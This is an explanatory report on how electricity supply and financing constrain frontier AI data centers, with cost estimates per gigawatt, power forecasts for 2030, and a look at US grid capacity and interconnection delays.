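# Electricity limits on frontier AI development and the choice of who finances it

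## Why do electricity and money limit the size of AI systems?

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train them in data centers, which are buildings or campuses full of specialized computer chips. The biggest data centers can now draw as much electricity as a mid-sized city. The largest one known to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI, is in New Carlisle, Indiana. Amazon owns it, Anthropic uses it, and its computers have a capacity of 1,037 megawatts (MW), just over one gigawatt (GW). A campus that size costs tens of billions of dollars. A developer that wants to train a bigger model or serve more customers therefore has to find a site with enough electricity and someone to pay for it.

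### Training a model and running it

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists mainly of a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, computers process an enormous quantity of text and repeatedly adjust the weights until the model predicts the text well. Engineers measure a training run by counting its arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations). Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts recent frontier runs at around 10^26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Running the finished model for users is called inference. A single chatbot answer takes about 10^14 FLOP, so one training run uses about as much arithmetic as a trillion answers.

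Ostrovsky reports that the experiments, dead ends and unreleased models that come before final training runs use many times as much computing as the runs themselves. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that AI's electricity was split roughly equally among training, experiments and inference, though this looser count presumably includes more under "training" than the final run of each flagship model. Training favors a single huge site because it ties many thousands of chips together for months, while inference is easier to split across many places.

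Developers keep adding computing power because larger training runs have so far produced more capable models, which have brought in customers. The computing used to train a frontier model grows about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. ChatGPT grew from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to roughly a billion in June 2026, by Ostrovsky's figures. Each use also takes more computing as people hand whole tasks to AI agents, programs that plan, call software tools and check their own work over many steps. Jensen Huang, who led the chip maker Nvidia until the autumn of 2026, estimated on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that an agent needs 15 to 100 times as much computing as a person using the model. Huang had an interest in selling chips, so his estimate deserves some caution, but Ostrovsky also finds that agents use substantially more energy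 than chatbots.

Better chips slow the growth in training power but don't stop it. A training run's power draw equals its total computation divided by the chips' computation per unit of energy and by the length of the run. Epoch AI found that training computation grows 4- to 5-fold a year, while the efficiency of leading chips improves by 40% a year and runs get 26% to 50% longer each year. Dividing 4.5-fold growth in computation by 1.4 for efficiency and 1.4 for run length gives 2.3-fold yearly growth in power, close to the 2.2-fold growth that Epoch AI measured directly.

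### Power, energy and capacity

Power is the rate at which energy is used. A gigawatt is a billion watts, which Quartz (2026) compares to the output of a large nuclear power plant. A site that draws one gigawatt uses one gigawatt-hour of energy each hour and 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) over a full year. The average American household uses about 29 kilowatt-hours a day, a steady 1.2 kilowatts, so a gigawatt could supply roughly a million homes. Grid planners worry more about power than yearly energy because supply has to match demand at every moment. A region with plenty of electricity over the year may still have no spare gigawatt on a hot August afternoon.

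Data center announcements often give a figure in gigawatts without saying whether it refers to IT power or facility power. IT power is what the computers can draw, and facility power adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI's *Methodology* converts IT power to facility power by multiplying it by 1.2 for hyperscalers (companies such as Google or Amazon that own very large cloud data centers) and by 1.4 for most other owners. Both figures describe capacity, the most that a site can draw. Average use is typically 60% to 80% of capacity, because machines sit idle at times and need maintenance. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's database have 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power, which implies average use of about 12 to 16 GW.

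The chips that do the arithmetic, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), account for less than half of a site's power. Epoch AI estimated the power use of a data center at full load, using specifications for Nvidia's GB200 servers. For every watt the GPUs draw, the rest of the server, including ordinary processors and the links between chips, draws another 0.53 watts. Network switches and management computers add 14% to the servers' total, and cooling, lighting and losses add 40% to that combined total. Multiplying 1.53 by 1.14 by 1.4 gives 2.44 watts of facility power for each watt in a GPU, so the GPUs take about 40% of the whole. In a site with one gigawatt of facility power, about 410 MW goes to the GPUs, 215 MW to the rest of the servers, 90 MW to other IT equipment and 285 MW to cooling, lighting and losses. If that last category added 20% instead of 40%, as it does for a hyperscaler,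 the GPUs' share would rise to about 48%.

Cooling takes so much electricity because engineers pack the chips tightly so they can exchange data quickly. A cabinet of 72 Nvidia GPUs, a little over two meters tall, uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data center. Air cannot carry away that much heat, so operators pump liquid through metal plates on the chips and release the heat outdoors.

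### What a gigawatt costs

Estimates of an AI data center's capital cost per gigawatt differ mainly because they count different power. Epoch AI's current model gives $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings, cooling and electrical works. The typical figure per gigawatt of facility power is about $30 billion, because some of that power goes to overheads rather than IT equipment; dividing $38 billion by an overhead factor of 1.3 gives $29 billion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave an older figure of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, which excludes even the network switches.

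Huang's numbers are much higher. In August 2025, on Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), he put the cost of a gigawatt at $50 billion to $60 billion, with about $35 billion going to Nvidia. A sponsored article in The Information later quoted him as saying "as much as $50 billion", which makes the low end of his earlier range the maximum. In August 2026 he gave $60 billion, up from about $30 billion some five years earlier. A separate estimate by the manufacturer Foxconn falls in between, but it comes through a weak secondary source, Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

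| Estimate | Kind of gigawatt | Total | Computing hardware | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, December 2026 | IT power | $38B | $26B | $12B |
| Huang, August 2025 | not stated | $50–60B | about $35B (Nvidia's part) | $15–25B |
| Huang, August 2026 | not stated | $60B | about $40B (Nvidia's part) | about $20B |
| Foxconn, for Vera Rubin | not stated | up to $47B | about $32B (racks) | about $15B |

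Most of the gap between Epoch AI's estimate and Huang's comes from the hardware. Epoch AI applies the same price per watt to every site, regardless of its chips, because it holds that the cost of AI chips per watt has barely changed over time. That doesn't fit well with Nvidia's account of its own sales. Huang put the company's revenue per gigawatt at $18 billion for its Hopper chips, $25 billion for the next generation, Grace Blackwell, and $40 billion for the newest, Vera Rubin. Epoch AI's figure of $26 billion for computing hardware is close to the one for Grace Blackwell. Replacing that figure with Rubin's $40 billion raises Epoch AI's total from $38 billion to $52 billion. The remaining $8 billion of the gap comes from buildings, power equipment and other items that Huang did not break down.

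He did not say whether his figures count IT or facility power. If they count facility power, his total is twice Epoch AI's. In 2025, when Grace Blackwell was the main product, he put Nvidia's part at $35 billion, which is inconsistent with the $25 billion he gave for the same generation a year later. Some of the rise also comes from Nvidia selling more of the parts, such as processors and networking, that customers used to buy elsewhere.

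Epoch AI's estimate probably fits the data centers already running better than Huang's does. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Rubin's first production shipments brought in nearly $20 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-center sales in the quarter that ended in October 2026. Most of those sales therefore still came from other products. A developer ordering a Rubin site today should expect a cost closer to Huang's estimate. Google and Amazon can avoid part of Nvidia's profit margin by filling some of their sites with their own chips. Ten gigawatts cost $300 billion by the lowest estimate and $600 billion by the highest.

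Electricity is a small part of the expense. Epoch AI also modeled the yearly cost of a site with one gigawatt of IT power, spreading the price of servers and buildings over their useful lives, and estimated $8.5 billion a year. The model assumes 71% average use, a cooling overhead of 14% and a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, which gives an electricity bill of about $590 million, or 7% of the total. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* gives the same share for power generation. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports an analysis by Stacy Rasgon of the research firm Bernstein that puts electricity at $1.3 billion a year. That figure is based on a price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and, in effect, full load around the clock. Even that would be only about a seventh of the yearly cost. The lifespan of the servers affects the yearly cost far more than electricity does.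 The site costs about $13 billion a year if they last three years and about $7 billion if they last seven.

Electricity limits AI much more through its availability than through its price. By Epoch AI's method, each dollar of servers costs about 24 cents a year and each dollar of buildings about 13 cents. For $26 billion of servers and $12 billion of buildings, that comes to roughly $21 million a day, which the owner of a finished site pays whether or not the power is on. The electricity would cost less than $2 million a day. An owner would therefore pay double or triple the usual rate for electricity to switch the machines on a few months sooner, and suppliers with a gigawatt ready to deliver know this.

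### Where the money comes from

A company that sells equity sells shares in itself, which give buyers part of any future profit and usually votes, but the buyers lose their money if the company fails. Debt doesn't change who owns the company, but lenders want interest and repayment on schedule, so they look for steady income or assets they could resell. According to the sponsored article in The Information, AI chips worry some lenders because they lose their value over an estimated six years, while assets such as cable networks were built to last for decades. Charles Fisher, finance chief of the cloud company Lambda, called that worry flawed, and Nick Robbins of CoreWeave, another cloud company, said that older Nvidia chips still earn strong returns well past their expected life. Both companies rent out such chips, so they have an interest in the answer. If a developer leases instead, a cloud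 company or property investor has to raise the money to buy the buildings and chips. The developer signs a contract to rent them for years, and the landlord's lenders consider whether it can pay. Leases can also hide how much a company owes. According to Fortune (2026), the credit-rating agency Moody's counted some $662 billion in data-center leases that had not yet begun and so did not appear on the balance sheets of the large technology companies.

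Newer developers have the most trouble with borrowing. Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that the frontier labs were growing faster than their balance sheets and credit could support, and that it had invested nearly $50 billion in them. A developer in that position needs either a richer company to guarantee its debts or investors who will buy very large amounts of equity. Sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds such as Abu Dhabi's Mubadala or the Qatar Investment Authority, can buy that much equity and wait many years for a return. Many of them draw on oil and gas income. They also answer to governments, which may want more from a deal than profit.

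### How the two shortages meet

Economists call an input a binding constraint when it is the one holding back growth, so that more of any other input would not help. Whether power or money binds first is in dispute, and Epoch AI's newsletters have doubted that either is the immediate obstacle. One from December 2025, listed in *AI energy use*, argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think, and another from August 2026, listed in *AI data centers*, judged that financing was unlikely to be the first blocker. An input can still give its owner leverage well before it stops growth altogether, because delay costs developers so much.

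Nvidia has used that leverage in its own deals. It secured land, power and buildings at SoftBank Energy's Portsmouth campus, where OpenAI will use an initial 4.25 GW, and the site will host only Nvidia's computing equipment. Nvidia also promises some smaller cloud companies a minimum revenue, which reassures their lenders, and takes a share of what they earn above that minimum.

A government with money or electricity to offer can bargain in the same way, and it may ask for things that a supplier would not, such as shares in a leading developer or data centers on its soil. The Gulf monarchies, above all the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, have large state funds as well as the gas, sunshine and open land to power new sites. Their money matters to the industry, and Josh You of Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, the Gulf's outlet to the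 sea, could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

Owning part of a developer and hosting its computers give a foreign state different kinds of power. A shareholder has a claim on profits and, unless the parties agree on a passive stake, may also have votes, a board seat or information that the public does not get. A state can own shares while the computers stay in Indiana or Texas. A host may own no shares, but the machines are on its territory, under its laws and on its power supply, so it could cut the electricity or, at the extreme, seize the equipment. If the site runs a model for users, a working copy of the weights has to be there too. A single agreement can combine ownership and hosting, for instance when a fund buys shares on condition that the developer builds in the fund's home country.

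## How much electricity will frontier AI need by 2030?

Recent forecasts are that the largest training run of 2030 will need 4 to 16 GW and all American AI data centers will need roughly 50 to 100 GW. Those are large amounts even for the United States, whose power plants can produce about 1,300 GW. The ranges are wide partly because small differences in yearly growth compound and because forecasters disagree about how much AI capacity already exists.

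### From computation to gigawatts

Forecasters usually estimate the power for a future training run by starting from a past run whose hardware is public. In August 2024 Epoch AI used Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta had trained for 72 days on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip is rated at 700 watts, and its share of the servers, network and cooling brings the total to 1,700 watts, so 16,000 chips need 27 MW.

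Llama's training run took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Training computation was growing about fourfold a year, so Epoch AI expected the largest run of 2030 to take 2 × 10^29 FLOP, or 5,000 times as much. It expected power to grow far less, for three reasons. Chips were getting 28% more efficient each year, which would make them about 4 times as efficient by 2030. Training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones would double the computation per watt, because chips process shorter numbers faster. Runs were also getting 20% longer each year, so by 2030 they would spread the work over three times as many days. Together these would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24. Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives about 200, so the 2030 run would need about 200 times Llama's 27 MW, or roughly 6 GW.

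A year later, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for power companies, reviewed the same assumptions with Epoch AI's help. The table combines evidence from EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) with Epoch AI's later measurement of chip efficiency. Each row changes one assumption and keeps the other three the same.

| Assumption | Value in 2024 | Later evidence | Power in 2030 with the new value |
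|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in computation | 5,000-fold by 2030 | 3.6- to 4.9-fold a year since 2018 | 2.5–16 GW |
| Chip efficiency | 28% better each year | 40% for leading chips | 3 GW |
| 8-bit numbers | double the efficiency | in partial use, full gain unproven | 11 GW if there is no gain |
| Length of runs | 20% longer each year | growth could slow to 10% | 10 GW |

Leading chips have improved faster than Epoch AI assumed, although Nvidia's B200 improved on the H100 by only 27% a year. Developers have also adopted lower precision. The Chinese developer DeepSeek and Nvidia have both trained models at least partly with 8-bit numbers, but EPRI doubts that developers will get the full doubling, since less precise arithmetic can degrade training. Runs have also lengthened faster than assumed. That can't last, because a run of more than about 15 months would be overtaken by one that started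 later on better chips. EPRI expects runs to lengthen by only 10% to 20% a year from now on.

The estimate depends most on how fast training computation grows, which outsiders now have trouble checking. The assumed growth held until early 2025, when xAI released Grok 3, which took about 4 × 10^26 FLOP to train, 20 times as much as OpenAI's GPT-4 two years before. On Epoch AI's path, the largest run of mid-2026 would have taken about 7 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers disclose little about their newest models, and Ostrovsky's figure for recent runs, around 10^26, is too rough to show whether they kept up.

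EPRI's own forecast divides 4.2-fold yearly growth in computation by yearly efficiency gains of 33% to 52% and by the expected growth in run length. With the middle values of 42% for efficiency and 15% for run length, power grows 4.2 / (1.42 × 1.15), or 2.6-fold, each year. Frontier runs drew 100 to 150 MW each in 2025, and EPRI forecasts 1 to 2 GW each in 2028 and 4 to 16 GW in 2030. Ostrovsky's later figure of 10 GW falls within the 2030 range. These forecasts estimate how much power developers would use if they could get it. EPRI did not model whether anyone could deliver that much.

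### What developers have built

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much higher forecast in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected the power demand of the largest training cluster to grow tenfold every two years, from 100 MW in 2024 to 100 GW in 2030. A 100 GW cluster would use more than a fifth of the electricity the United States produces today.

Aschenbrenner's forecast has been about right so far. xAI's first Colossus data center in Memphis opened in September 2024 with 100,000 H100 chips and soon had a peak capacity of about 150 MW. Its successor, Colossus 2, was the largest AI site in September 2026, at about 946 MW of IT power. By November, Amazon's New Carlisle site had passed it with 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, came third with 824 MW. Epoch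 AI estimates these figures from cooling equipment, permits and chip counts. About 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle's capacity could plausibly be anywhere from 740 to 1,450 MW. Amazon may also divide the site among several jobs, whereas Aschenbrenner was forecasting training clusters.

The next steps he projected look much harder to reach. By Epoch AI's measure, the IT power of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That is about fivefold growth every two years, half of what he expected. If this continued, the largest site would have about 6 GW at the end of 2028 and about 31 GW at the end of 2030.

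Current construction is behind even that pace. The biggest project on Epoch AI's list, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, when the trend implies about 3,600 MW. New Carlisle should reach 1,925 MW the same year. The list leaves out projects not yet under construction, and Epoch AI finds that developers can build a working data center on empty land in under two years. A larger site could still appear by the end of 2028, but construction would have to speed up sharply for one to reach 10 GW by then.

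Computing capacity has grown faster than power. Epoch AI found that the record for computing at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year, while power has grown 2.3-fold a year. Computing per unit of power has therefore risen about 43% a year, close to the 40% that Epoch AI measured from the chips themselves. The two largest sites also differ in efficiency. In November 2026 Epoch AI still called Colossus 2 the world's largest AI data center, apparently by computing capacity, even though New Carlisle could draw more power.

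### The total for American AI

Developers run many training jobs at once and also serve users, so AI's national power demand is much larger than that of any single training run. EPRI assumed that the world had 10 GW of AI capacity in 2025, half of it in the United States, and projected US capacity to 2030 in several ways. Extending the growth of Nvidia's installed chips gives 60 GW, and an estimate of how fast chip factories could expand gives 70 GW. The total would be 50 GW if spending by the large technology companies kept growing 40% a year, and 30 GW if it grew only 5% a year, as Bloomberg Intelligence forecast. EPRI's headline forecast was more than 50 GW.

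In July 2025 Anthropic, which was campaigning for faster permits, told the government that the American AI industry would need at least 50 GW by 2028. That would have required tenfold growth in three years from EPRI's starting point.

That starting point now looks far too low. Epoch AI later estimated that AI data centers worldwide had about 30 GW of capacity in the last quarter of 2025, three times EPRI's figure for the same year. Growth during the year can explain only part of the difference. RAND, a research institute whose estimate EPRI used, put capacity at 10.7 GW at the start of 2025. Even at the 64% yearly growth that EPRI derived from Nvidia's chips, capacity would have reached only about 18 GW by December. The remaining 12 GW probably comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

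The higher count makes the forecasts for 2030 look much less extreme. EPRI's assumption of a 50% American share would give the United States 15 GW at the end of 2025. In a dataset of large AI computers, the American share is 75%, which would give it 22 GW. From those starting points, American capacity would have to grow by 17% to 27% a year to reach 50 GW at the end of 2030. Reaching 50 GW in 2028, Anthropic's date, would take growth of 30% to 50% a year. Ostrovsky expects American AI to need 100 GW in 2030 if the trend continues, which would take growth of 35% to 46% a year.

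Actual growth in 2026 seems to have been at least that fast. Epoch AI's database covers an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing, and its 96 sites have 19.6 GW of facility power. Dividing 19.6 by 0.44 gives about 45 GW worldwide in late 2026, up by half from 30 GW a year earlier. This estimate is rough because the 44% refers to computing rather than power and dates from September, when the database had 86 sites. Still, it suggests that the United States will pass 50 GW before 2030 unless growth slows sharply. Reaching 100 GW would require several more years of growth at close to the current pace.

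### Forecasts for all data centers

Most official forecasts cover every kind of data center, including those that store files and run ordinary websites. They also count energy over a year, so they are hard to compare with forecasts of AI capacity. The most widely used forecast is from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA forecasts that the world's data centers will use about 950 TWh in 2030, or 3% of all electricity, up from 485 TWh in 2025. The research firm Gartner forecast a similar total of 980 TWh in November 2025. For the United States, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in December 2024 that data centers would use 6.7% to 12% of the country's electricity in 2028, up from 4.4% in 2023. EPRI converts that to 74 to 132 GW of capacity.

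The next table restates some of these forecasts as average power use, assuming that AI data centers use 70% of their capacity on average, the middle of Epoch AI's range.

| Forecast | What it covers | Stated figure | Average use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2025 | American AI in 2028 | at least 50 GW | at least 35 GW |
| EPRI, August 2025 | American AI in 2030 | over 50 GW | over 35 GW |
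| Ostrovsky, July 2026 | American AI in 2030 | 100 GW | 70 GW |
| IEA, 2026 | AI-focused sites worldwide in 2030 | three times the 2025 level | about 32 GW |
| IEA, 2026 | all data centers worldwide in 2030 | 950 TWh | 108 GW |
| Gartner, November 2025 | all data centers worldwide in 2030 | 980 TWh | 112 GW |

The IEA expects AI-focused data centers worldwide to use less power in 2030 than EPRI expects for the United States alone. AI accounted for about 15% of the 415 TWh that data centers used in 2024, and AI-focused use rose 50% in 2025, to about 93 TWh, or an average of 11 GW. The IEA expects that to triple by 2030, which gives an average of about 32 GW. The IEA's 2025 figure is also lower than Epoch AI's, whose 30 GW of capacity would draw 18 to 24 GW on average. Part of the gap comes from timing, since Epoch AI measured capacity at the end of a year of fast growth while the IEA counted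 use over the whole year. The IEA may also leave out AI chips in data centers that mostly do other work.

The two outlooks are hard to reconcile for the United States. IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that American electricity use will rise by close to 2% a year to 2030. The country used an average of about 477 GW in 2023, so five years of growth at that rate would add about 50 GW across all uses, including electric cars and air conditioning. Ostrovsky's 100 GW of AI capacity alone would add 55 to 60 GW of average use. Either AI will grow more slowly than its recent trend or the IEA's national forecast is too low.

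### Why the forecasts differ

Forecasts that add up announced projects can easily overstate demand. A developer who needs one site may ask several utilities for power, and each utility may include the full request in its own forecast. Other projects come from land speculators who have neither chips nor tenants. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) lists more than 350 campuses of over 100 MW that developers have announced since early 2021. North America accounts for 80% of the planned power in the 2025 proposals, and the largest proposals are for campuses of several gigawatts that would run their own power plants off the grid. The IEA checks such plans by satellite and found that only about a fifth of American projects with on-site gas power had started clearing land or building. Even real projects can inflate a forecast, because developers often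 request a bigger grid connection than they need at first and take years to fill a data center with servers.

The biggest companies' flagship projects have a much better record. In August 2025 EPRI listed a 1.2 GW site in Abilene that OpenAI and its partners planned to finish in 2026. By November 2026 the site had 824 MW of IT power, or about 1.0 to 1.15 GW of facility power. EPRI also noted that Microsoft had paused later phases of its Wisconsin campus and might cancel or delay them, but that campus is now the largest on Epoch AI's list of future sites. A forecaster who discounts every announcement equally would therefore underestimate the companies that train frontier models.

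Efficiency is another source of disagreement. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. If AI search replaced all conventional internet search, simple text queries would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centers use now. Yet the electricity use of AI-focused data centers rose by half in 2025. At a tenth of the energy per task, 50% more electricity would power 15 times as many tasks of the same kind. Some of the energy saved went to more demanding tasks, such as making a video or running an agent, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

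Cheaper computing can also encourage developers to buy more of it. DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in early 2025 for training models with about a tenth of the computation of similar American ones. Every large American cloud company then announced a substantial increase in AI investment for the year. EPRI notes that developers may use better chips to train a larger model with the same power, rather than the same model with less. Forecasts that simply subtract efficiency gains from demand will therefore tend to be too low.

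How much national AI capacity a training run implies depends on how that capacity is divided between training and use. In 2024 Epoch AI guessed that the biggest company might control a third of American AI capacity and put 80% of it into a single run. The run would then use 26% of the national total, so a 6 GW run would imply at least 23 GW of American AI data centers. Disclosed runs have used a far smaller share. Grok 3's 150 MW was about 3% of American AI capacity at the start of 2025, if half of RAND's global figure of 10.7 GW was in the United States. The rest went to other companies, experiments and serving users.

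Estimates of the split between training, inference and research vary by company. OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on training, $2 billion on inference and $1 billion on research computing in 2024. Facebook reported in 2022 that inference took 70% of its AI power capacity, training 20% and experiments 10%. Agents could increase inference's share. *AI data center energy in 2026* (Mytton, 2026) notes that agents also use ordinary processors and storage. National demand could therefore keep rising even if training runs stopped growing, and more of it could come from smaller sites around the country.

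### Is the demand overstated?

Amory Lovins, an energy analyst who co-founded the research group RMI, argued in May 2025 that forecasts of AI's electricity demand were probably inflated and that utilities risked building plants nobody would need. People who hold this view can point to a 1999 *Forbes* article in which Peter Huber and Mark Mills predicted that computers and the internet would use half of America's electricity within about a decade. Data centers used 4.4% in 2023. Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher, helped refute that prediction. In *Understanding AI Energy Use*, he and Masanet argue that many recent assessments of AI's effects lack rigor and that all such effects are deeply uncertain.

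The 2026 data support part of this case. Data centers still use only around 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). Most of the on-site gas projects that the IEA tracked had not started construction, so adding up every announcement would give far too high a total. The IEA has also kept its central forecast for 2030 close to the one it published in April 2025, despite many new projects since then.

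But the evidence contradicts the stronger claim that efficiency would keep AI's electricity use from growing much. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports growth of 17% for all data centers, in line with the IEA's projection, against 3% for global electricity demand. The major AI providers also reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue as a year before, so customers were using and paying for the new capacity. The internet forecast failed because Huber and Mills greatly overestimated how much power computers were already using, whereas the later count of existing AI capacity was three times the earlier one.

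Demand could still fall short if customers or investors lose interest before 2030. The IEA says data centers have become too expensive for companies to fund themselves, so their growth now depends on how investors view AI. For the next few years, though, the IEA considers the most aggressive growth less likely because of shortages of equipment, chips and grid connections. It expects a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need to last through at least the end of 2027. If AI uses less electricity in 2028 than Anthropic predicted, that won't necessarily mean Lovins was right about demand, because developers may have been unable to get the power and chips they wanted.

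## Where does the supply of electricity fall short?

A data center in the United States may be unable to get electricity for four reasons. Its region may have too few power plants to meet the highest demand of the year. The grid may lack the lines and substations to deliver the power. The makers of turbines and transformers may be sold out for years. Neighbors may persuade a county or state to block the project. The mid-Atlantic states are mainly short of power plants. Texas has cheap electricity most of the time, but its prices are too low to pay for new gas plants. In August 2026, the Texas grid operator stopped approving connections for large data centers.

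### Power plants

Grid operators plan around firm power, the supply they can count on in the hour of highest demand. PJM runs the grid for 67 million people between Chicago, New Jersey and North Carolina. When planning for that hour, it counts nuclear plants at 95% of their rated capacity, coal at 84%, gas at 78%, onshore wind at 34% and solar at 13%, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Gas loses some credit because fuel deliveries can fail in winter storms. Solar gets little because demand can peak when there is little or no sun.

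US nameplate capacity grew by 172 GW after 2010, to 1,318 GW. But when CSIS applied PJM's ratings to the whole US fleet, it found that firm capacity had stayed flat or even declined, because wind and solar had replaced coal plants. This caused little trouble for years because demand was flat too. CSIS concludes that the country now has effectively no spare capacity, and that every new gigawatt of data centers needs a new gigawatt of firm supply in the same region.

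That conclusion applies to the hours of highest demand. For the rest of the year, many plants could produce more, and coal plants ran at only 42% of capacity in 2023. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2026) found that companies can add little capacity before 2030, so existing gas and coal plants would supply 55% to 85% of any demand above the group's baseline forecast.

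Firm supply is growing too slowly. *Breaking the speed limit* (Hertz-Shargel and Seiple, 2026), a paper from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, estimates that the US needs 13 to 16 GW of new gas plants a year from 2026 to 2035. It added about 4 GW a year from 2023 to 2025. S&P Global's *Navigating US data center energy demand* forecasts 55 to 65 GW of new gas capacity on the grid between 2025 and 2030, or about 9 to 13 GW a year, with the shortage at its worst through 2028 and 2029.

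### Two growth rates

Since 2000, power to data centers has grown by an average of 19% a year and grid capacity by 2%, according to a widely reported analysis by the insurance broker Howden, cited in Arshad (2026), *A ‘mismatch in timing’*. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* wrongly treats this difference in growth rates as demand being ten times supply. The same article reports that data centers took 0.1% of grid capacity in 2000 and 5% in 2025.

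Those two shares fit the growth rates. Over 25 years, growth of 19% a year multiplies a quantity by 77 and growth of 2% multiplies it by 1.6, so the data centers' share should have risen about 47-fold, from 0.1% to just under 5%. The rates alone don't show a shortage, because an industry that starts from almost nothing can grow very fast for years without straining the grid.

Comparing growth in gigawatts is more useful. S&P Global counted 64.4 GW of grid power supplied to American data centers and crypto mines in 2025, up 25%, or about 13 GW, in a year. If a grid of 1,318 GW grew by 2%, it would add 26 GW, twice that increase.

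Howden's 2% overstates the grid's recent growth, though, because the average includes a gas boom from 2001 to 2005, when companies built more than 220 GW. Since 2010, rated capacity has grown by only about 12 GW a year, and firm capacity has barely grown. Data centers now add about as much demand each year as the grid has typically added in rated capacity, and electric cars, heating and new factories need power as well. These figures are stronger evidence of a shortage than the ratio of 19% to 2%.

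Howden also estimated that if data centers keep growing at current rates and their share of the grid stays at 5%, they will have to get up to 58% of their power, or roughly 110 GW, elsewhere by 2030. That implies total demand of about 190 GW. Reaching that from S&P Global's 64.4 GW would take growth of 24% a year, close to the pace of 2025 but well above Howden's long-run average. The 5% share is only an assumption, and Howden considers the outcome unlikely.

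### The comparison with China

China builds power plants about ten times as fast as the United States. China's National Energy Administration reported about 277 GW of new solar and 80 GW of new wind in 2024. The country also added about 54 GW of thermal plants, mostly coal. The United States added 30 GW of solar, a record, and 5 GW of wind that year, according to CSIS. The table also includes 4 GW of gas for the United States, the recent average, and uses PJM's ratings for both countries, including about 80% for gas and coal.

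| Added in a year | PJM rating | US, rated | US, firm | China, rated | China, firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 13% | 30 GW | 4 GW | 277 GW | 36 GW |
| Wind | 34% | 5 GW | 2 GW | 80 GW | 27 GW |
| Gas and coal | about 80% | 4 GW | 3 GW | 54 GW | 43 GW |
| Total | | 39 GW | 9 GW | 411 GW | 106 GW |

China's 411 GW of new rated capacity provides only about 106 GW of firm power, so quoting the rated figure as new supply for AI overstates it about fourfold. The American total falls by about the same proportion, which leaves China's lead at more than ten to one. The calculation is rough because PJM's ratings reflect American weather and habits, and the table leaves out batteries, dams, nuclear plants and retirements. China also needs much of the new supply for other users, since its electricity use grew 6.8% in 2024.

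### How a power plant joins the grid

A finished power plant can't sell electricity until the grid operator has approved its connection, a process called interconnection. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) describes the usual process. The plant's developer files a request and waits its turn. Engineers then add the plant to a computer model of the grid and simulate the flow of power at peak demand. If the plant would overload a line or a transformer, the operator sends the developer an estimate of the cost of a stronger one. A developer who accepts the estimate gets a second study, on the physical connection, and a second quote. The parties sign an agreement only after these steps, and the utility then starts building the upgrades.

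The median power plant waited less than 20 months for interconnection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Plants that came online in 2025 took a median of five years from the first request to commercial operation, according to Berkeley Lab research cited in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Much of the wait comes before construction. For agreements signed in 2023, the median time from request to agreement was 34 months.

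Queues form largely because a place in line has been cheap and valuable. Many grid operators took requests in order of arrival and charged little, so developers filed early, before they had customers, and sometimes filed for the same project in several places to see which was cheapest to connect. Developers have withdrawn 72% of all requests made since 2000. Each withdrawal can force engineers to repeat the studies for projects further back in the queue, because those studies may have assumed that the departing project would pay for an upgrade. In one extreme case, a new study raised a wind farm's upgrade bill from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm was running. Uncertain costs and long waits give developers more reason to file speculative requests, which makes the queue longer.

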